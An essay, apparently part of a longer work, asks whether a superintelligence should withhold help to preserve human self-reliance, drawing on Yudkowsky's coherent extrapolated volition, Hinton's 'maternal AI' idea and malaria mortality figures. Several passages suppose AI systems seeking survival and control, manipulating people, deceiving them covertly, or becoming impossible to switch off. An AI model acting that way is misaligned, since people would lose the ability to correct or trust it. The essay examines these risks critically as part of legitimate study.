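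A poor family does not grow out of its difficulties just because time passes. In the earlier example of a poverty trap, waiting would have left the family that had $700 of animals with fewer animals. Some governments become more capable with time, but others lose their trained nurses and tax officials.

Most poor adults also already have the ability that a parent is trying to develop. They raise children, farm and trade, and when they cannot buy a net at full price, it is often because they lack money. Evidence that children give up sooner when adults take over their tasks is therefore no reason to refuse a family a cow. Likewise, free nets did not stop families from buying nets, but this doesn't show that a teacher can safely do a pupil's fractions, because the pupil, unlike the family, needs practice.

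Ellerman was right that parents, teachers and donors face similar questions, and the six conditions are an attempt to list them. But the answers may differ. A parent may make a reluctant child learn something, because the child cannot yet judge what she will need. A donor has much less right to decide what adults should learn, even when its judgment is good.

States also differ from children and poor families in that the people who decide are often not the people who go without. If Hana leaves her jacket open, she gets cold and has a reason to try the zip again. If a finance ministry does not replace the money for clean needles, drug users, not the minister, catch HIV. So withholding help gives a government a weaker reason to learn, unless the people who lose the help can make it respond.

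## Does the lesson carry over to a superintelligence?

An aid agency decides how much help millions of strangers get, and a superintelligence might one day decide this for everyone. If it could solve most human problems, its designers would have to decide which ones it should leave alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed a version of this question more than twenty years ago, when he proposed coherent extrapolated volition.

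### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. A helper who hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him.

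Yudkowsky lists six things the helper could do instead. They differ in what Fred would probably take away for the next pair of boxes.

| What the helper does | Does Fred get the diamond? | What he takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Advises him to ask for box B | Yes, if he listens | The helper knows about boxes |
| Opens both boxes and lets him look | Yes | Look inside first |
| Hands him box B | Yes | Perhaps that he needn't choose carefully |
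| Destroys box A with a flamethrower | Yes | Nothing about choosing |
| Secretly moves the diamond into box A | Yes | He is good at guessing |
| Lets him make his own mistake | No | Perhaps to take more care |

Secretly moving the diamond is the worst of these for self-reliance, because Fred becomes more confident without becoming more able. A superintelligence could do the same on a large scale, for instance by stopping epidemics before anyone noticed them, so that people credited their own hospitals.

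Letting Fred err is the only option that leaves him without the diamond. Yudkowsky includes it as a way to teach Fred to choose carefully, but that works only if more care would have made a difference. If the boxes look identical and Fred can't open them, he can learn only that he was unlucky.

### When the AI should act

Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would do for humankind what the helper tries to do for Fred. It would work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and act where those wishes agree.

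Yudkowsky thought the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The further it looks ahead, the stranger people's wishes may become. If our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand, he thought that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake there is. He also thought the AI should leave options open and wait where the future depends on choices people have not yet made.

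Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky partly took back the rule about agreement. He worried that people would find such rules hard to remove if programmers built them in at the start, so he moved them to a list of things humanity might choose afterwards. He was still revising the whole proposal and said he might scrap it within a year.

Under this rule, the AI's role in a problem depends on how many people agree about it. The AI could end malaria because nearly everyone would want it gone, but it would mostly stay out of how people live because they disagree about that. The rule doesn't consider whether people would become more capable by solving a problem themselves, though Yudkowsky cared about that too. He listed self-reliance, love and fun among the human qualities he wanted to protect. He guessed that people would want an AI to give "emergency first aid" to civilization without doing humanity's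 work for it. They might want it to set a few simple background rules that anyone could learn, rather than perfect every detail of their lives. As people grew wiser, their own votes would gradually replace the AI's guesses.

Samantha Atkins, one of Yudkowsky's early readers, objected that such an AI would still be an alien gift, fixing what humanity could not when humanity could be learning to look after itself. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would give people a breathing space in which to grow up. He added that because humans would have built and paid for the AI, its work would be, on an abstract level, humanity solving its own problems. The second reply is weaker than the first, because if a few programmers and their donors solved everything, nobody else would become more capable, just as a foreign donor building a hospital does not show that the health ministry can build one.

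### The AI as a mother

Yudkowsky was wary of comparisons with parents. He thought that someone helping a friend should act on what the friend would want only as far as the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should not go ahead, because people are bad at guessing what others want and enjoy meddling in other people's lives "for their own good". He called parents and children a dangerous exception to this rule. He also thought that a superintelligence would need different precautions from a human friend, but he did not say that it should be as free as a parent to overrule the people it helps.

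Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has embraced the comparison. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*). He expects capable AI systems to try to stay alive and gain control, and he doubts that people can keep them submissive, because they could manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Zhao (2025) quotes him as saying, "We are the babies, and the AI is the mother." He thinks most AI mothers would keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they would not want their children to die.

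Hinton is worried about survival, and his mother-and-baby comparison gives little guidance on when the mother should hold back. If people are like babies, she should hardly ever do so, because babies are the clearest case in which withholding help doesn't build self-reliance. But mothers also want their babies to grow up, and would think something had gone wrong if a child stayed an infant for good. The comparison therefore needs an account of how humanity would grow up.

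Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, told Egan that Hinton's framing was wrong and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, preferred building collaborative relationships between people and AI. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could only simulate it, and the simulation might not last when incentives change. TechCentral.ie (2026), which reports this, adds that scholars dispute whether humans have a maternal instinct at all.

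The people being helped need the AI to keep acting as if it cared, with or without the chemistry of caring. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) studies this in a tiny simulated world where people ask for water that may be clean or poisoned. A "mother" network judges the actions of a "child" network and is then removed. Afterwards, a learned veto stops the child from choosing harmful actions, however much reward they would bring. In one experiment, networks with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the paper has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto, as Hinton's proposal requires.

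Other researchers reverse the roles, with humans as the parents. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends autonomy-supporting parenting, in which humans would gradually relax control as the AI develops. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) traces morality back to mammals' care for their offspring and aims to develop something similar in machines. A father who lets his daughter cross the road alone can take her hand again if she runs into traffic, but people who had relaxed their control of a superintelligence might not be able to regain it.

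Two philosophers of technology come closest to the question of self-reliance. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, considers machines as caregivers for humans. According to Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Christian thinks such machines might in effect spoil us. Rousse connects this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that people could become passengers on a cruise ship that machines run, and lose the knowledge needed to maintain their civilization. In Rousse's view, a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to act for herself.

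Hardly anyone seems to have compared a superintelligence with an aid donor. In some ways a donor is a closer match than a parent, because it helps adults and is not accountable to them.

### Problems within reach

Comparing parenting, aid and AI assistants suggested six conditions under which withholding help builds self-reliance. The first is that people can do the task themselves. A superintelligence might be good at judging whether they can, and people have solved many problems that once looked hopeless.

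What people can do without help depends on how long they have. Given a thousand years, they might cure every disease, but someone who falls ill this year needs the cure now. Humankind also doesn't become more capable simply by growing up, as children do. Its knowledge can grow, but a war or the collapse of its universities could shrink it. The best reply to these difficulties is that a superintelligence can bring more within people's reach, for example by supplying one missing step in a proof and leaving the rest to them.

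The second condition is that people lack practice rather than an input such as money or a tool. A sick child needs a malaria cure as an input, while a biologist gets practice from finding one. In the Turkish classrooms, the same pupil went without the answer and got the practice. But if a superintelligence withheld a cure, the child would go untreated so that the biologist could practice.

Fighting a disease does teach a whole society, as a defender of withholding help could point out. The country builds laboratories and trains scientists, and both later help other patients. But scientists can also train on problems that aren't killing anyone.

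### The price of withholding a cure

Malaria shows why the third condition, that people can survive failing and undo the damage, matters. According to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), the disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, or roughly 1,670 a day. About 95 per cent of the deaths were in WHO's African region, and most were of children under five.

Suppose a superintelligence could provide a cure that would end these deaths at once, and that people would need ten years to find it without its help.

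| What the superintelligence does | Deaths before malaria ends |
|---|---|
| Gives the cure now | 0 |
| Gives a hint that cuts the search to one year | 610,000 |
| Gives a hint that cuts the search to three years | 1.8 million |
| Withholds the cure, and deaths fall steadily to zero over ten years | 3 million |
| Withholds the cure, and deaths stay at the 2024 level | 6.1 million |

Suppose the search made 100,000 people better scientists. Even in the milder of the last two cases, 30 people would have died for each scientist who improved. A good hint did no harm to pupils practising maths, but giving only a hint here would still lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

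The example leaves out that the world already has good tools against malaria. WHO says that wider use of newer nets, vaccines and other tools helped prevent a million deaths in 2024. But the world spent only $3.9 billion on malaria that year, against a 2025 target of $9.3 billion, so many people die because nobody pays for what they need. This weakens the case for withholding a cure even further. Malaria has been killing people for thousands of years, and if desperate need were enough for the world to learn to deal with it, the world would have learned by now.

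But it matters that somebody keeps the skill of developing malaria drugs. WHO reports confirmed or suspected resistance to the main type of drug in at least eight African countries, and a new cure might stop working too. If that happened when the superintelligence was no longer there, people who had never developed a drug would not know how to make another. That is a reason to keep training researchers as well as giving people the cure.

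The best reply from those who want some problems left to people is that most failures kill nobody. A mathematician who spends five years on a wrong proof loses only that time. The third condition therefore rules out withholding cures, but a superintelligence could still safely leave many other problems to people.

### Guaranteed support

The fourth condition is that other support stays in place, and a superintelligence could meet it better than any parent. It could guarantee everyone food, medicine and safety while leaving them harder problems to work on.

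If the AI promises to step in only when many lives are at risk, that guarantee might itself make people try less. A government could neglect its flood defences because it knows the AI will hold back the water. This is the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a more caring helper is easier to exploit.

One reply is that a superintelligence could follow a published rule more firmly than any aid minister. But an AI that acts on what people would want on reflection could hardly let them drown to enforce a rule. It could threaten only losses they can bear, such as letting a football pitch flood while protecting the houses. A better reply is that in the Kenyan villages where people expected twelve years of basic income, they did not work less than their neighbours. People who feel secure may still try hard if they can gain something by it.

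### A helper that stays

Hana's father wants her to learn to close her jacket partly because he won't be with her at school. Parents usually die before their children, and aid donors eventually leave. A superintelligence might last as long as humankind does, so people might never need the abilities it replaced. The fifth condition, that people will need the ability later, is therefore the hardest to meet in the case of superintelligence.

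The usual reply is that people need insurance in case the system breaks down, falls into the wrong hands or turns out to have bad aims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organization may keep the legal right to switch an AI off, and physical access to the switch, but be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. People need to be able to reverse the arrangement in practice, which independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed handovers would make easier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the danger to dependence on the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, and warns that people may lose the skills they would need to take back control.

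The amount of insurance worth buying depends on the risk. Suppose that keeping enough farmers, engineers and doctors in practice to manage without AI costs 2 per cent of the world's output each year, and that an AI breakdown without them would destroy the equivalent of ten years' output. Keeping them in practice is then worthwhile if the chance of a breakdown in any one year is more than 1 in 500. Few people would claim to know that the risk from an untested technology is lower than that.

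*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much practice people need. In the model, human ability holds up until AI reaches a critical level of capability, then collapses and recovers extremely slowly. People keep most of their ability if they do 20 per cent of tasks without AI, and occasional AI failures help by forcing them to practise. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how skills fade. The paper also overstates its evidence when it says such tools always erode ability, since the Polish colonoscopy study it cites had no comparison centre and calculators mostly did no harm. Still, if something like 20 per cent is right, people could accept most of the help on offer and keep most of their ability as a safeguard.

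People who can farm and run power stations could cope if a superintelligence stopped working, but these skills would not stop a hostile one. Against that danger, it would be more useful to notice the superintelligence's bad aims early and be able to refuse its help while refusing still works. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to have an off switch during development, but he thought they would eventually have to set the AI irrevocably in motion. After that, people would depend on the AI to shut itself down if it concluded that they would want it to.

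### Asking people

The sixth condition, that people share the aim of becoming self-reliant, is easier to check with adults than with toddlers. A parent can't ask a toddler whether she wants to struggle with a zip so that she will be more independent later, but adults can answer such questions. A mathematician who wants to find a proof herself can tell the AI not to reveal it, and a patient who wants a cure can ask for one.

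If one mathematician asks a superintelligence for a proof and publishes it, all the others lose the chance to find it themselves. They could agree to wait, but an engineer might need the result for a bridge. As with the families who were offered deworming pills, each person's choice affects the others, so individual consent isn't enough to decide whether the superintelligence should help.

A superintelligence could try to decide when to help by working out what people would want on reflection, but predicting that people would consent doesn't mean they have. If it withheld a cure because people would prefer to find it themselves if they knew more, it would be overriding every patient who asked for it. Yudkowsky warned against this kind of meddling between friends. Hinton says we need AI mothers because you can fire an assistant but, as TechCentral.ie quotes him, "you can't fire your mother".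 A superintelligence may be impossible to dismiss, but that would be a serious loss for adults, who could neither refuse its help nor insist on it.

But people's requests in the moment are also a poor guide. The Turkish pupils who kept asking for answers did not notice the harm. According to Rousse, Christian thinks a good carer often goes against what someone wants right now for their own good. Rousse adds the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their desires. For example, a student may want the answer and also want to be someone who doesn't need it.

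One way to respect both desires is to let people limit the AI's help in advance. The student could tell the AI on Monday not to give her answers until Friday. But Rousse warns against an AI that holds people rigidly to what they once said they wanted, because part of caring about something is being able to change one's mind. The AI should let her cancel the arrangement, perhaps after an hour's delay.

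Most of malaria's victims are children under five, who are too young to consent. Their parents would have to decide for them, and it is hard to imagine many choosing to wait.

### Better timing

Human tutors do not know when to step in, but a superintelligence might, because it could watch each learner closely and compare her with millions of others. The objection that we don't know when to help is therefore weaker against a superintelligence that holds back than against a parent who does.

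It is unclear how much the timing of help matters, since fitting help to the child made no difference in the block-building replication. The tutors may have fitted it too inaccurately, in which case a better judge of when to help might do more good. Or timing may matter less than people expect.

An AI that times its help perfectly also creates a new problem. If a pupil knows that it will always step in just before her efforts become pointless, she never has to decide for herself whether to keep trying, which is a skill she will need whenever the AI is not there. She may also infer from its silence that the problem is solvable and that she is close.

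Timing help for humankind would be harder still, because the AI would have to predict how whole societies would develop over generations. Yudkowsky thought that if a young AI found people's wishes too uncertain to extrapolate, it should leave the problem pending rather than guess.

### Self-reliance as an excuse

Helpers also have an interest in giving less, because it usually saves them something, and appealing to self-reliance makes the saving sound generous. Officials gave dependency as a reason for cutting food rations in Africa in the 2000s and American aid in 2025.

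A company that controlled a superintelligence could do the same, for example by withholding a cheap cure in the name of human independence while selling an expensive treatment. The AI might also have aims of its own. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a selfish superintelligence, stronger than humans, would have an incentive to rule like a rational autocrat instead of seizing everything. Economists usually use that term for a ruler who leaves his subjects enough to keep them producing. Such a ruler would probably teach people skills that raised output but not those that would let them do without him.

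Helpers can also make excuses to keep helping when they benefit from it. Some of the organizations that ran American health programmes abroad had a financial incentive not to hand them over, and a company that charges for an AI may prefer customers who can't manage without it.

People can look for signs of this without being as clever as the helper. They can check whether the helper saves money or gains power by refusing, whether it still helps those who hear its reasons and ask again, and whether it lets others provide what it withholds. If it blocks others from supplying the cure, its concern for people's independence is probably not sincere.

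The best reply is that a superintelligence built to have no selfish aims would have no use for excuses. Nobody yet knows how to verify that an AI has no selfish aims, but suppose someone did. Human donors have a good reason to stop helping one village when the money could help another. An AI that can produce a cure at almost no cost has no such reason, so it would have to defend every refusal by saying that it was good for the person refused. Kant objected to governments that treated their subjects this way.

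### Teaching as well as solving

A superintelligence could often avoid choosing between solving a problem and withholding the solution, because it could solve the problem and also teach people how. It could hand over the malaria cure today, so that nobody died waiting for others to learn, and then explain how the cure works and train laboratories in the affected countries to produce it and develop the next one. A similar approach worked for the programmers who had the assistant write their code and then asked it about the code, though there were only two of them.

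Teaching can also protect abilities that people rarely think of as skills. Rousse describes four abilities that caring about something requires: noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. If a worker feels that something is wrong and an AI drafts her complaint, it saves her time but also does the thinking that would have turned her unease into a demand. It could instead ask her what happened and what she wants changed, and let her write the complaint. Rousse offers no experiment showing that people lose these abilities when an AI does the work. The evidence on persistence and maths makes the idea plausible but doesn't prove it.

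Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would harm people by arguing with them, or even by showing its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. He may be right about moral questions, since few people could judge an argument from something so much cleverer than they are, and they might give in. His concern does not apply to a malaria cure, because people can test whether it works.

Teaching also can't always make people self-reliant. A child will eventually understand everything her tutor knows about wooden blocks, but a cure might depend on biology that no human could master in a lifetime. The AI could then give only a simplified explanation, and people would still depend on it however patiently it taught.

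### Insurance and worth in itself

People want self-reliance for two reasons that are easy to confuse. It protects them if the helper fails or has bad aims, and solving one's own problems may be worth something in itself. If a superintelligence were certain to last forever and remain kind, only the second would still be a reason for people to solve problems themselves.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) relies partly on it. The paper describes hypothetical people who let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, and calls them "happy slaves". They would be comfortable, but the paper argues that their lives would lose any coherent meaning. Rousse has a similar fear, that nothing much will matter to people.

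Parenting and aid offer evidence mainly about self-reliance as insurance against losing help. In most of the experiments, researchers removed the helper and measured what people could do. Children rebuilt the pyramid alone, pupils sat an exam without a chatbot, and families in West Bengal were still doing better years after the charity had gone. These results show whether people could cope if the help stopped, but not whether that ability would be good for them if the help never stopped.

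The evidence on well-being comes closer. Children whose parents support their autonomy tend to be happier, and Dutch children felt less competent after receiving help they had not asked for. But autonomy in this sense is not self-reliance. And if self-reliance mattered only because it made people happy, a kind superintelligence could look for other ways to make them happy. Someone who thinks self-reliance matters in itself would still object, and studies of parents or donors could not show whether that view is right.

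The two reasons recommend different policies.

| | Insurance | Worth in itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the ability | Enough people to take over | Anyone who values it |
| Which abilities | Growing food, running power stations, treating disease, checking the AI | Whatever a person cares about |
| Does practice on solved problems count? | Yes | People disagree |
| When the reason would lapse | If the helper were certain to stay and to be good | Never, whatever the helper is like |

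Neither the need for insurance nor the value of solving problems ourselves justifies withholding a cure. Insurance requires trained people, but they can learn while patients recover. Solving a problem may be worth a great deal to the person who solves it, but it is hard to argue that this outweighs the life of somebody else's child.

Preserving the value of doing things ourselves does not always require a machine to hold back. Computers have played better chess than any human for about two decades, and people still play, because they can choose not to ask the computer for the next move. Science is different, because something can be discovered for the first time only once. A superintelligence could leave some discoveries for scientists, but they might then feel like children hunting for eggs that an adult has hidden.

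That objection is weaker for questions whose answer is partly a decision, such as how people should live together or what they should become. Rousse thinks that people create their values by caring about things and acting on them, so an AI could not simply look those values up. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to find, and expected that people would have to reach the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". If they are right, a superintelligence that left such questions open would not be withholding the answer, because there is none until people decide.
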